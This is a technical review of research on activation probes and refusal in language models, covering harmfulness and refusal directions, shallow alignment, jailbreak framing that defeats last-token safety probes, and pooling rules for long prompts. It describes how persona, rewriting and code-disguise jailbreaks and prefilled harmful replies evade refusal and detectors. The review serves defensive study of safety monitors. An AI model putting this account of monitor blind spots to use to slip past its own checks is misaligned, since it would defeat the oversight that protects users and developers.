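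The model still uses the message, since the template's activations get all their information about the request from it. But an attack can succeed by disrupting only a few template tokens. In a further experiment, Leong and colleagues intervened only in the template region while the model generated its response, and the model complied with harmful requests whose wording they hadn't changed. Common jailbreaks also interfered strongly with the signal that probes detected at those tokens.

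Leong and colleagues call this signal harmfulness, whereas Zhao and colleagues find that activations at the end of the template cluster by whether the model refuses. These results are compatible because, in ordinary pairs of harmful and harmless requests, the harmful ones are mostly the ones the model refuses, so a probe trained on them could detect either property. The template probes also identified harmful content during the response, which favours the harmfulness interpretation because a model that is complying is not refusing anything.

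### How refusal fades as the response goes on

Safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes and has much less effect on what follows, which *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) called shallow alignment. *SafeSteer* (2026) encountered this problem when it searched ordinary responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the tokens most closely connected with safety. The search mostly returned line breaks, which the paper attributes to the model's inability to sustain a refusal beyond the opening tokens.

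*Any-Depth Alignment* measures how refusal declines by starting a harmful reply for the model and letting it continue. Models refused nearly 100% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, when they wrote the whole reply themselves. When the first 25 tokens of a harmful reply were supplied, they refused less than 10%. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate took more tokens to fall, but was below 25% at 100 tokens. The models tested date from 2023 (Llama 2) to August 2025 (OpenAI's gpt-oss), so the exact rates may not apply to models of late 2026.

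Developers can train a model to refuse partway through a harmful reply by inserting refusals at random points in the first hundred or so tokens of such replies. With 500 harmful tokens in place, a version of Gemma 2 9B trained this way refused 58.1% of AdvBench requests, compared with 0.4% for the standard version. The improvement shrinks as the harmful text gets longer, and it is fragile. After 50 steps of ordinary instruction tuning on harmless data, refusal at 100 tokens dropped from 90% to 10%. The training extended how far into a response the model could refuse, but did not make it refuse regardless of position.

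### Reading harm from a re-inserted header

A model that doesn't refuse may still represent harmfulness. To look for this representation, *Any-Depth Alignment* trains linear probes at two token positions in partly written responses. One probe uses the last token the model generated. The other uses a token from an assistant header inserted right after it, usually the word for the assistant's role.

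The training set had 20,000 benign and 10,000 harmful responses, each cut to 500 tokens and sampled every 25 tokens, for 600,000 samples in all. Harmful and benign samples therefore came from the same positions in the response, so the probe couldn't use position to tell them apart. Always guessing "benign" would be right two-thirds of the time. Probes on the header exceeded 99.5% accuracy on held-out responses and beat probes on the last generated token at every layer in every model family tested.

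The choice of inserted token mattered. In Llama 3.1 8B, the role word was often the best, sometimes better than the last token of the full header. A single control token from the header also worked well, as did the word "assistant" alone. A plain line break was far worse, so the effect depends on tokens associated with the start of a reply, not just on the extra computation that one more token allows.

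One weakness of the training data is that a single source, a GPT model finetuned to misbehave, wrote all the harmful responses, while the benign ones came from public collections of chats. A probe could partly be detecting the writer's style. The same doubt affects the depth test, where the probe flagged nearly 100% of harmful replies at every depth up to 2,500 tokens, because the same GPT model wrote those replies too. (The paper reports these as refusal rates, but for the probe a "refusal" means that the classifier stops the output.)

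Jailbreak prompts are a better test because the tested model writes the harmful text itself. With the probe running every 25 tokens, the success rate of four attacks on Gemma 2 9B fell from over 50% to 2%. The probe also flagged only 0.4% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless requests that contain alarming words. Style is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

A version without a probe inserts the header, lets the model write up to 20 more tokens, and stops the response if they contain a refusal. After 500 harmful tokens, this restored refusal in Gemma 2 9B to between 79% and 94%, depending on the dataset. It worked less well on a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, yet the probe still detected nearly all of that model's harmful replies. The activations at the header must therefore carry information about harm as well as the coming decision to refuse, so harm and refusal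 are less cleanly divided between the two slots than the clustering results suggest.

### Old signal or new computation?

*Any-Depth Alignment* describes the header as unlocking a safety assessment that the model already holds. The experiments don't establish this, because an inserted token makes the model compute new activations from all the text so far and doesn't change those at the last generated token.

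The model may have classed the text as harmful while writing it, in which case the activations at the header only collect that earlier result. Or the earlier activations may represent only what the text is about, and the model classes it as harmful only on reaching a token where training has taught it to decide whether to refuse. Finding a representation of harmfulness at the header therefore doesn't establish that the model classed the text as harmful while writing it.

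One experiment in the paper supports the idea of a new computation. Several internal features linked to refusal in Gemma 2 were almost inactive throughout a harmful response, then spiked at the inserted header. But the experiment used only one prompt, and the tool for extracting the features had been trained on the version of Gemma 2 without chat training. The features also concern refusal, so a harm signal could still have been present in another form.

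The weaker result at the last generated token also doesn't establish whether the signal already existed, because that token might be "the" or half a word, and the evidence of harm could be spread over many tokens before it. A fairer comparison would give the second probe activations pooled over the whole response. If that probe performed as well as the header probe, the case for an existing signal would be much stronger.

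A developer who only wants to stop harmful output has little reason to care whether the signal existed before the header was inserted, because the check works either way and takes about 25 milliseconds. But the difference matters a great deal for explaining the model's behaviour, because a high score at an inserted header doesn't show that the model had already recognised the harm and carried on regardless.

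### Directions in the response itself

More direct evidence comes from Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, who extracted directions from response tokens without inserting anything. They averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of each response and computed two differences, each scaled to length 1:

response harmfulness = mean(harmful responses) − mean(benign responses)

response refusal = mean(refusals) − mean(harmful responses)

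To get harmful responses, the researchers removed the refusal direction while the model answered harmful prompts. The difference between harmful and benign responses can reflect the topic of the request, but the difference between harmful responses and refusals can't, because both came from the same prompts.

Together with the two directions from the prompt, this gives four directions to compare. Around layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, all four nearly coincide, so a researcher who works only at that layer can't separate harmfulness from refusal, whichever token they choose. At layer 27, the two harmfulness directions still align with each other, as do the two refusal directions, but the harmfulness directions are close to perpendicular to the refusal directions. This is evidence that each concept keeps much of its direction from prompt to response.

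Chua and colleagues then measured successful jailbreaks of three kinds at layer 27:

| Attack | Harmfulness in the prompt | Refusal in the prompt | Both directions in the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the model a persona | active | suppressed | strongly active |
| Automated rewriting of the request | suppressed | active | strongly active |
| Disguising the request as code | suppressed | suppressed | moderately active |

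The persona attack matches the pattern Zhao and colleagues describe, in which a jailbreak suppresses the model's representation of refusal but not its representation of harmfulness. Automated rewriting does the reverse, so a detector that reads only the last user token would probably miss this attack.

Chua and colleagues conclude that models recognise harmful content while writing it, but that the signal in the response comes too late for them to change course. This conclusion calls for caution because the response harmfulness direction may partly track topic, as noted above. The researchers also plotted each kind of attack at the response token where its signal was strongest, and choosing the token after seeing the scores tends to make a signal look stronger than it is. The refusal direction was active in the rewritten prompts and in the responses to two of the attacks, although the model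 complied every time. Either something overrode it, or it represents something broader than refusal.

### Training the two directions together

HARC is also the name of a training method that uses the four directions. Let *p*ₕ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the last user token and the harmfulness direction, and *p*ᵣ the same for the last post-instruction token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss to minimise is:

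*L* = max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ)

The margin *m* is the level both similarities should reach. If *m* were 0.3 and a persona attack gave *p*ₕ = 0.35 and *p*ᵣ = 0.05, the loss would be 0 + 0.25, and training would raise only the refusal similarity. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive similarity. The same rules apply to the averaged response tokens. Other loss terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original.

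The average success rate of four attacks fell from 43% to 9% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 13% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Unnecessary refusals on XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama. Ordinary finetuning on the same data lowered the attack success rate on Llama to 16% but raised unnecessary refusals to 24%, so the benefit seems to come partly from the directions and not only from the extra examples of refusal.

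The results give less support to the idea that training at both positions is necessary. Chua and colleagues argue that training at the prompt alone is insufficient because some attacks hide the harm until the response begins. But versions trained only at the prompt or only at the response reduced successful attacks about as much on average as the version trained at both, though they differed in which attacks they stopped best. The combined version was better at avoiding unnecessary refusals.

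Requests disguised as code remained the hardest case, and their success rate on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues suggest that the loss has little effect on these requests because their activations are almost perpendicular to both directions. That explanation is doubtful, because a cosine changes fastest at a right angle. Training on plainly worded harmful requests may simply not carry over to disguised ones. Anyone with access to the weights can also remove the defence easily, since training on about 160 harmful examples was enough.

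### Naming a direction

Subtracting the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones produces a direction at any token position. In Llama 2, the directions computed at two positions a few tokens apart are nearly perpendicular. The dataset's labels therefore don't justify calling such a direction "harmfulness". High accuracy on ordinary requests doesn't justify it either, because harm and refusal almost always coincide in those requests.

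Calling a direction a "harmfulness direction" requires evidence from cases where harmfulness and refusal differ. The direction should score harmful requests high even when the model accepts them, and harmless requests low even when the model refuses them. Steering along it should also change whether the model says a request is harmful. A researcher who wants to use the name for the response tokens as well needs to repeat the test on those tokens, preferably with harmful and benign texts on the same topics. Until then, a plain description such as "the difference between harmful and harmless requests at the last post-instruction token, layer 12" is safer.

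A developer who extracts a direction at the end of the chat template and uses it to detect harmful requests may have built a refusal detector. It would score well in testing, but it would flag harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses and miss harmful requests that the model accepts, which are the ones the detector is meant to catch.

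## Reading a safety probe at the last token of the prompt

Many detectors of harmful requests score only the activation at the last token before the model's reply. The usual reason, given by Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) in *False Sense of Security*, is that attention lets this activation combine information from the whole prompt. Using one activation also gives a single score, so the developer doesn't need a pooling rule. *Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but*, a paper on two-step safety systems, found that the last token's final activation was enough for a robust detector of unsafe prompts.

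Saving computation is a weaker reason to read only the last token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. A developer can therefore score every token with little added computation. The case for the last token then depends on whether the model carries evidence of harm forward from earlier tokens to that position.

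### One score that controls a refusal stage

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSwitch*, built a safety system around a readout of this kind. Two small networks, called probers, read the model's activations. One estimates the probability that the instruction is harmful, and the other estimates the probability that the model will comply. The system multiplies the two:

*p*(harmful response) = *p*(harmful instruction) × *p*(compliance)

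If the result is above 0.5, the system replaces the model's output head (the matrix that turns final activations into scores for the next token) with a "refusal head", which Han and colleagues finetuned on refusals that explain their reasons. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

The system needs a good score from the probers because leaving the refusal head on all the time makes the model refuse too many harmless prompts. The original Llama 3.1 8B complied with 58.1% of the requests in SORRY-Bench, a benchmark with 45 categories of harmful instructions. With the refusal head always on, it complied with 2.3%, but its score for answering harmless XSTest prompts fell from 73.5 to 36.5. When the probers controlled whether the head was on, the model complied with 6.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests and scored 62.5 on XSTest.

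A low score from the first prober alone keeps the refusal head off. If it gives a 0.2 probability that the instruction is harmful, the product can't exceed 0.2, however likely the model is to comply.

Letting the model generate a few tokens of its reply before probing improved the compliance prober but made the harmful-instruction prober worse. This fits the evidence that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. The main experiments used activations from after the third generated token.

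An earlier version of the paper, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (2025), describes how the researchers tried to stop the probers from learning sentence structure. GPT-4 wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, turning one about poisoning a neighbour's dog into one about desserts for a party. The precaution was sensible, because when Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content of requests with harmless content and kept the grammar, their last-token probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the altered requests. After GPT-4o reworded these harmless versions, the probes flagged at most 17%.

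Han and colleagues also saw signs that one token might not be enough. One miss they report is a request to insult someone's parenting, which followed two harmless tasks in a list. They suggest that SafeSwitch wrongly flags some XSTest prompts because it uses only the final token's activation and may lose context from earlier tokens.

### Harmful requests inside misleading framing

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested the last-token readout on harmful requests inside jailbreak framing. Doda used the released SafeSwitch prober for Llama 3.1 8B and trained equivalents for Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. All the probes were trained on requests without jailbreak framing. Doda then scored unseen SORRY-Bench requests both plain and inside jailbreak templates from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests and attacks. The framed set had 900 prompts.

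| Share of prompts flagged at the last token | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| The same requests inside framing | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The first two rows use the same requests, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the drop. The probes also flagged over 99% of AdvBench requests and at least 96% of HarmBench requests when they had no framing.

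The false-positive rates are high but not unusual. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful. The last-token probes in *False Sense of Security* flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest prompts.

Doda argues that lowering the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because the probes would flag even more harmless prompts. They would, but it isn't clear how many more, since all the published rates use a threshold of 0.5. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold set on one dataset doesn't transfer to another, so a poorly placed threshold may account for some of the misses.

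The experiment tests one prober at the end of the prompt, without the compliance prober or the three generated tokens, so the miss rates may not apply exactly to the full SafeSwitch system. But if the first prober misses a request in the full system, the refusal head never runs and can't correct the mistake.

### Wider probes and probe-visible energy

The probers first compress each activation to 64 numbers, a step that might discard the evidence needed to recognise a framed request. Doda tested this by retraining them with wider layers and measuring the share of framed harmful requests they flagged:

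| Width of the first layer | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| 128 | 74.3% | 83.1% | 58.2% |
| 256 | 75.8% | 90.4% | 54.6% |
| 512 | 76.3% | 91.9% | 56.2% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 87.6% | 55.7% |

The narrow layer's limited capacity is not a sufficient explanation, because detection did not rise with width in every model. With a layer 16 times as wide, detection was about six points higher in Llama, almost unchanged in Mistral and about eight points lower in OLMo 3.

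The evidence may still be present at the last token even if the probe misses it, because training on plain requests doesn't teach a probe to use a feature that helps only with framed ones. Training a new probe at the last token on both harmful and harmless framed requests would test this more directly.

Doda next measured how much of the difference between two groups of prompts a probe can use. A prober's first layer multiplies the activation by a matrix *W*, so any part of the activation that is perpendicular to every row of *W* has no effect on the score. For a direction *d*, the probe-visible energy is the share of its squared length that lies in the space spanned by those rows. With Π as the projection onto that space:

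*E*(*d*) = ‖Π*d*‖² / ‖*d*‖²

Suppose activations had only three numbers and *W* used the first two. The direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) has length 1, and its visible part is (0.6, 0, 0), so its energy is 0.36. Doda calculated the energy of four directions, each the difference between two average activations at the last token:

| Difference between | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
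| Plain harmful and harmless training prompts | 9.0% | 12.3% | 12.6% |
| SORRY-Bench and harmless XSTest prompts | 6.7% | 5.3% | 7.6% |
| Caught and missed framed requests | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| Missed framed requests and harmless training prompts | 3.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |

The last row has the lowest values in every model. Doda concludes that the framing shifts activations away from the contrast the probe learned, in directions to which the probe is barely sensitive.

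This result follows partly from how the groups were formed. The probe classed the missed requests as harmless, so the visible part of their difference from harmless prompts will tend to be small. Llama's activations have 4,096 numbers, so a random direction would have an energy of 64/4,096 on average, or about 1.6%. At 3.5%, the missed requests are hard for the probe to detect, but their difference from harmless prompts is still about twice as visible as a random one.

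Doda also compared the difference between caught and missed requests with the difference between plain harmful and harmless prompts. When projected onto the part of the activations the probe uses, the two differences pointed largely the same way, with a cosine similarity of 0.68 to 0.78. Without the projection, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.39. The probe seems to catch a framed request when its last-token activation still resembles that of a plain harmful request.

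### Scores at the request's own tokens

Doda applied the same probes at every token to see whether the missed requests were detectable earlier in the prompt. This required finding the request inside the framing, so Doda searched for the request's exact sequence of tokens.

| Framed requests missed at the last token | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number missed | 250 | 118 | 328 |
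| Number located | 87 | 65 | 127 |
| Average highest score within the located request | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.946 |
| Average score at the last token of those prompts | 0.174 | 0.168 | 0.121 |

All 279 located requests scored as unsafe at one or more of their own tokens but as safe at the end of the prompt. Plain harmful requests didn't show this drop, averaging at least 0.889 at the last token in samples of 50 from SORRY-Bench and 50 from AdvBench. Doda infers that the failure is positional, meaning that the probe can detect evidence of harm at the request but not at the end of the prompt.

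The search found only 40% of the missed requests, and the analysis excludes the rest. Because the search required an exact match, the analysis probably underrepresents templates that alter the request's wording.

A more serious problem is that harmless prompts also get high scores at some tokens. Taking the highest score over the whole prompt flagged every framed harmful request, but also every harmless XSTest prompt. Using the maximum tends to raise false alarms because each extra token is another chance to cross the threshold. For Llama, the highest score averaged 0.998 on XSTest, the same as on the missed requests. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so a high score at an earlier token may not mean the same thing.

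Doda accepts that a single high score is unreliable and points instead to a pattern across the prompt, in which the score is high at the request and then drops sharply by the end. Harmless prompts also show this pattern. Llama's scores on XSTest average 0.998 at the highest-scoring token and 0.229 at the last token.

The XSTest maximum is taken over the whole prompt and the other maximum over only the request, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. The missing baseline is the share of harmless requests, of similar length and inside the same templates, that score above 0.5 at their own tokens. If that share were 10%, the position sweep would be good evidence that the probe detects harm at the request, but if it were close to 100%, the sweep would provide almost no evidence of this.

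### Scoring the whole sequence of activations

Doda's other approach tests whether the sequence of activations over the user's message is more like those of plain harmful requests or those of harmless ones. It doesn't use the probe's scores.

Doda first collected activations at the prompt tokens of equal numbers of harmful and harmless training prompts, then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which data vary most. Keeping the top 64 directions shortens each activation to a list of 64 numbers, *z*.

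Doda then fitted two hidden Markov models, one to the harmful sequences and one to the harmless ones. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as the output of a process that moves between a few unobserved states. Each model here has two states, and each state has a typical value and a spread for each of the 64 numbers. The model also learns how likely the process is to stay in a state or switch to the other.

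For a new prompt with *T* tokens in the user's message, both models give the probability density of the observed sequence, and the score compares them:

*s* = [log *p*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₜ | harmful) − log *p*(*z*₁, …, *z*ₜ | harmless)] / *T*, where *t* = *T*

If a 50-token message had a log-likelihood of −4,000 under the harmful model and −4,100 under the harmless one, its score would be 100/50 = 2. Without the division by token count, long messages would get more extreme scores simply because they have more tokens. Doda chose the threshold that best separated the training prompts and didn't adjust it for the framed requests or XSTest.

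| Result of the sequence method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framed harmful requests flagged | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Last-token misses recovered | 236 of 250 | 106 of 118 | 310 of 328 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

The method caught more framed requests than the last-token probe and flagged fewer than half as many XSTest prompts. Both were trained on the same kind of plain data, so the activations over the user's message contain information that separates these two test sets and that the last-token probe doesn't use.

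It isn't clear that the order of the activations matters. The score is a log-likelihood ratio per token, and Doda compared it with the last token and the maximum but not with a probe on averaged activations, so much of the improvement could come from using more tokens.

### Harm or framing?

None of Doda's experiments, including those in the appendices, used harmless requests inside the same templates. The harmful test prompts have framing and the harmless XSTest prompts don't, so the sequence method may be responding to the framing. Its low false-positive rate on XSTest doesn't rule this out.

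Length is another possible cue, since framing makes a prompt longer. Doda found that the rank correlation between message length and score within each set of prompts was between −0.03 and 0.29 for framed requests and between 0.30 and 0.48 for XSTest. These correlations are too weak for length to explain the scores within a set, but the main comparison is between sets, which differ more in length. Even within XSTest, longer harmless prompts tended to score as more harmful.

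Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, ran the missing control on detectors of their own. Their study covers transformers, the attention-based design described so far, and models that pass information between tokens by other means. The detectors are linear probes on activations averaged over up to 128 prompt tokens. The researchers trained one version on plain harmful prompts and plain harmless prompts that sound harmful. A second version also saw both kinds inside jailbreak templates. They then measured how often each version flagged harmless requests inside such templates:

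| Model | Type | Trained on plain prompts | Framed examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | transformer | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | transformer | 100% | 0% |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | state-space | 78% | 0% |
| RWKV-6 7B | recurrent | 0% | 0% |
| Zamba2 7B, attention output | hybrid | 100% | 0% |
| Zamba2 7B, Mamba output | hybrid | 100% | 100% |

On most of these models, a detector trained on plain prompts effectively detected jailbreak templates. It caught the framed harmful requests, but it would have flagged nearly any request in the same framing. Adding framed examples to the training set fixed this everywhere except at one site in Zamba2, and the retrained detectors still flagged all the framed harmful requests.

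These detectors differ from Doda's sequence method, and the templates may too, so their false-positive rates can't be applied to it. But both methods were trained on plain prompts and use many tokens, and both studies include Llama 3.1 8B. Until someone tests the sequence method on framed harmless requests, its recovery of 652 of the 696 misses can't count as evidence that it detects harm.

A detector can miss framed requests even when it doesn't depend on the last token. On RWKV-6, Bosco and Srinivasan's detector, which averages over 128 tokens, flagged every plain harmful prompt in one test but none of the same prompts inside a template that assigns the model a persona. However, a long template may have pushed the request beyond those 128 tokens.

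### Changing what the model computes at the end

The last token may be a poor place to probe for harm because an ordinary prompt doesn't require the model to classify the request there. *False Sense of Security* found that last-token probes trained on one set of harmful questions flagged at most 43% of requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. When the researchers asked Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models to classify these requests, the models got at least 96% right, which is some evidence that they can make the judgement when asked.

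David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, combine the two approaches. They add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the input, and read a linear probe at the last token of that instruction. The system then discards the added text, so it doesn't affect the reply. To find out which part of the instruction helps, they compared several versions on nine datasets of malicious prompts, each time leaving the tested dataset out of training. The table gives the average change in AUROC, in percentage points, compared with adding nothing:

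| Text added after the user's message | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 |
| An instruction to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 |
| An instruction to classify it as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 |
| An instruction to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 |

In Llama and Gemma, asking the model for a classification helped much more than asking it to read carefully. The labels "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign", except at a strict threshold that allows only 1% false positives, where naming the real classes helped. The gains were largest where the ordinary probe was weakest. On Llama, for example, AUROC on HarmBench rose from 81 to 91. Qwen was already close to the maximum and gained little.

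A probe that reads a single position can therefore improve when the model is led to gather the relevant information there. David and Fomin don't claim that the resulting probe reads harmfulness itself, and the success of meaningless labels supports that caution. A developer could use their method for SafeSwitch's first score and still store only one activation per prompt. Before letting that score control refusals, the developer would need to check how often it flags harmless requests in jailbreak framing.

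## Combining probe scores across a long conversation

Scoring every token avoids having to choose a single readout position, but a pooling rule must then combine the scores into one decision. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, which would produce about a million scores. Every pooling rule depends on an assumption about how much of the text will show signs of harm. When that assumption is wrong, a detector can give the wrong answer even if the probe scores each token just as it did in testing.

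### Pooling rules and their assumptions

In the formulas below, *s*ᵢ is the probe's score at token *i*, *n* is the number of tokens, and *x*ᵢ is the activation, which some probes first pass through a small MLP.

| Rule | Formula | Where it assumes the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*s*₁ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n* | throughout the text |
| Softmax | Σᵢ *a*ᵢ · *s*ᵢ, with *a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ/*φ*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/*φ*) | in the high-scoring tokens, if there are enough of them |
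| Attention | Σᵢ *a*ᵢ · (*v*·*x*ᵢ), with *a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*x*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*x*ⱼ) | in tokens that the probe has learned to treat as relevant |
| Maximum | max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) | possibly in a single token |
| MultiMax | Σₕ maxᵢ (*v*ₕ·*x*ᵢ) | in a few tokens, which may be far apart |
| Exponential moving average | max(*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ), with *m*ᵢ = *α* · *s*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) · *m*ᵢ₋₁ | in a short run of tokens |
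| Maximum of rolling means | maxᵢ (*s*ᵢ + … + *s*ᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) / *k* | in an unbroken stretch of about *k* tokens |

The softmax rule approaches the mean when its temperature *φ* is very high and the maximum when *φ* is very low. An attention probe learns two vectors, *q* for how much weight a token gets and *v* for what the token contributes, so a token can get a large weight without looking harmful. MultiMax has several vectors *v*ₕ, called heads, and each can reach its maximum at a different token. In the moving average, *α* sets how quickly older scores fade. At *α* = 0.5, the latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight, so the rule behaves much like a maximum.

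### Dilution and false alarms

Suppose a harmful request has 20 consecutive tokens that score +5 each, every other token scores −1, and the detector flags any text with a pooled score above 0. In a 100-token prompt, the mean is (20 × 5 − 80)/100 = +0.2. In a million-token prompt, the mean is (20 × 5 − 999,980)/1,000,000 = −0.99988. The last column of the table below shows what happens when one stray token scores +5 in a harmless text.

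| Rule | Request in 100 tokens | Same request in 1,000,000 tokens | One stray +5 in 100 harmless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | +0.2 | −0.99988 | −0.94 |
| Softmax (*φ* = 1) | +4.94 | −0.95 | +3.82 |
| Maximum | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Moving average (*α* = 0.5) | +5 | +5 | +2 |
| Maximum of rolling means (*k* = 10) | +5 | +5 | −0.4 |

With these scores, the mean exceeds 0 only if the request makes up more than a sixth of the text, however long the text is. A lower threshold for long texts would help only if harmless texts of that length all scored within about 0.0001 of one another, which is very unlikely.

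Softmax delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it. Each request token gets about 403 times the weight of an ordinary one, so the 20 together count as about 8,000 ordinary tokens. They get about 99% of the weight in a 100-token text but less than 1% in a million-token text. An attention probe learns the ratio between these weights but has the same limit. For the 20 tokens to receive half of the weight in a million-token text, each would need 50,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. Training on short texts does little to push the ratio that high.

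Kramár and colleagues show that an attention probe can still run cheaply on a long text, because each head needs only its current score *A* and the total weight so far. When a new token arrives with value *v*, the update is:

new *A* = *A* + *β* · (*v* − *A*)

Here *β* is the new token's share of the total weight so far, including its own. As the text grows, *β* shrinks, so later tokens move the score less. The order of the tokens affects the running score but not the final score. If a developer compared the running score with the threshold after every token, a request at the start of a long prompt could trigger the detector before the rest of the prompt diluted it, while the same request at the end could not.

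A maximum has the opposite problem, which Doda met even in short prompts: every additional token is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each harmless token crosses the threshold with probability 0.00001, independently of the others:

- for 1,000 tokens, 1 − 0.99999^1,000 ≈ 1%
- for 900,000 tokens, 1 − 0.99999^900,000 ≈ 99.99%

Real scores are not independent, which lowers the second figure. If the stray scores came in runs of 30 tokens, with the same number overall, about 26% of the long texts would contain a run. But the same clustering would also lower the rate for short texts, so a developer who has measured a 1% false-positive rate on 1,000-token texts has already accounted for clustering within them. A 900,000-token prompt contains 900 stretches of that length, and if the stretches are independent, the false-positive rate for the whole prompt is still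 about 99.99%. Correlation between stretches would lower it. If a prompt consists of one codebase, for example, its stretches may all contain alarming terms or all lack them. With perfect correlation the rate would stay at 1%, so the real rate could be almost anywhere between 1% and 99.99%, and the developer has to measure it on long texts.

### Moving averages

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic proposed the moving average as a remedy for dilution. They trained probes on models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family, using about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. They averaged the activations for each prompt during training, so they had to store only one vector per prompt. The trained probe scores each token separately, smooths the scores with the moving average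 (*α* = 0.5) and takes the highest smoothed score.

The researchers compared their probes with separate classifiers of several sizes, using log-space AUROC, which covers false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives extra weight to the low end. The probe scored with the mean did worse than the smallest classifier, which takes about 0.6% as much compute to run as the main model. The same probe scored with a moving average performed between classifiers that take 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. It matched a third probe that read a single token after an added question about whether the prompt was harmful. Changing only the scoring rule therefore recovered a good deal of information that the mean had hidden. The harmful test prompts included attacks by human red-teamers, but they had attacked other classifiers and didn't know about the probes.

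### Million-token prompts

Kramár and colleagues tested pooling rules on much longer inputs, using Gemini 2.5 Flash and requests for help with cyberattacks. They made long harmful prompts by combining a short request with code from several related software repositories, placing the request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. The long harmless prompts, built similarly from ordinary coding requests and repositories, averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

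The researchers trained only one probe, an attention probe, with long prompts. They set every threshold on short validation prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The test therefore measures whether a detector built on short texts still works on long ones.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
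|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (linear) | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% |
| Moving average (linear) | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% |
| Rolling attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% |

Both predicted failures appear in the results. The mean and attention probes work on short attacks and miss most long ones. The moving average and MultiMax catch nearly all the long attacks but raise many more false alarms. In Kramár and colleagues' results, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long texts and missed most of the long attacks, although they write that softmax weighting makes attention probes fire too often on long texts.

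The probe they selected for further experiments takes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then the maximum over windows. A request therefore gets a high overall score only if it produces high scores over a short stretch, and the rest of the prompt cannot dilute them. The researchers found no significant difference between this probe and their other best designs. They also had at most 436 long attacks that did not overlap with the training data, so the gap between 1.34% and 3.03% amounts to fewer than ten prompts, though the gap between 3% and 88% is clear.

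An automated search gives some independent support to maximum-based rules. Kramár and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve starting from an attention probe. In AlphaEvolve, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. The two designs they kept from the run both use maxima over tokens. The later one missed 4.76% of long attacks and flagged 1.72% of harmless long prompts. However, the search received feedback from some long prompts, which gave this design an advantage over probes developed only on short ones.

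The false-alarm rates also show how strongly errors at different tokens are correlated. MultiMax flagged 0.3% of short harmless coding prompts. Even if those prompts had averaged 10,000 tokens, a 900,000-token prompt would contain 90 stretches of that length, and MultiMax would flag about 24% of long prompts if its errors were independent. It actually flagged 7.76%. The comparison is rough, because most of a long prompt is repository code rather than coding requests.

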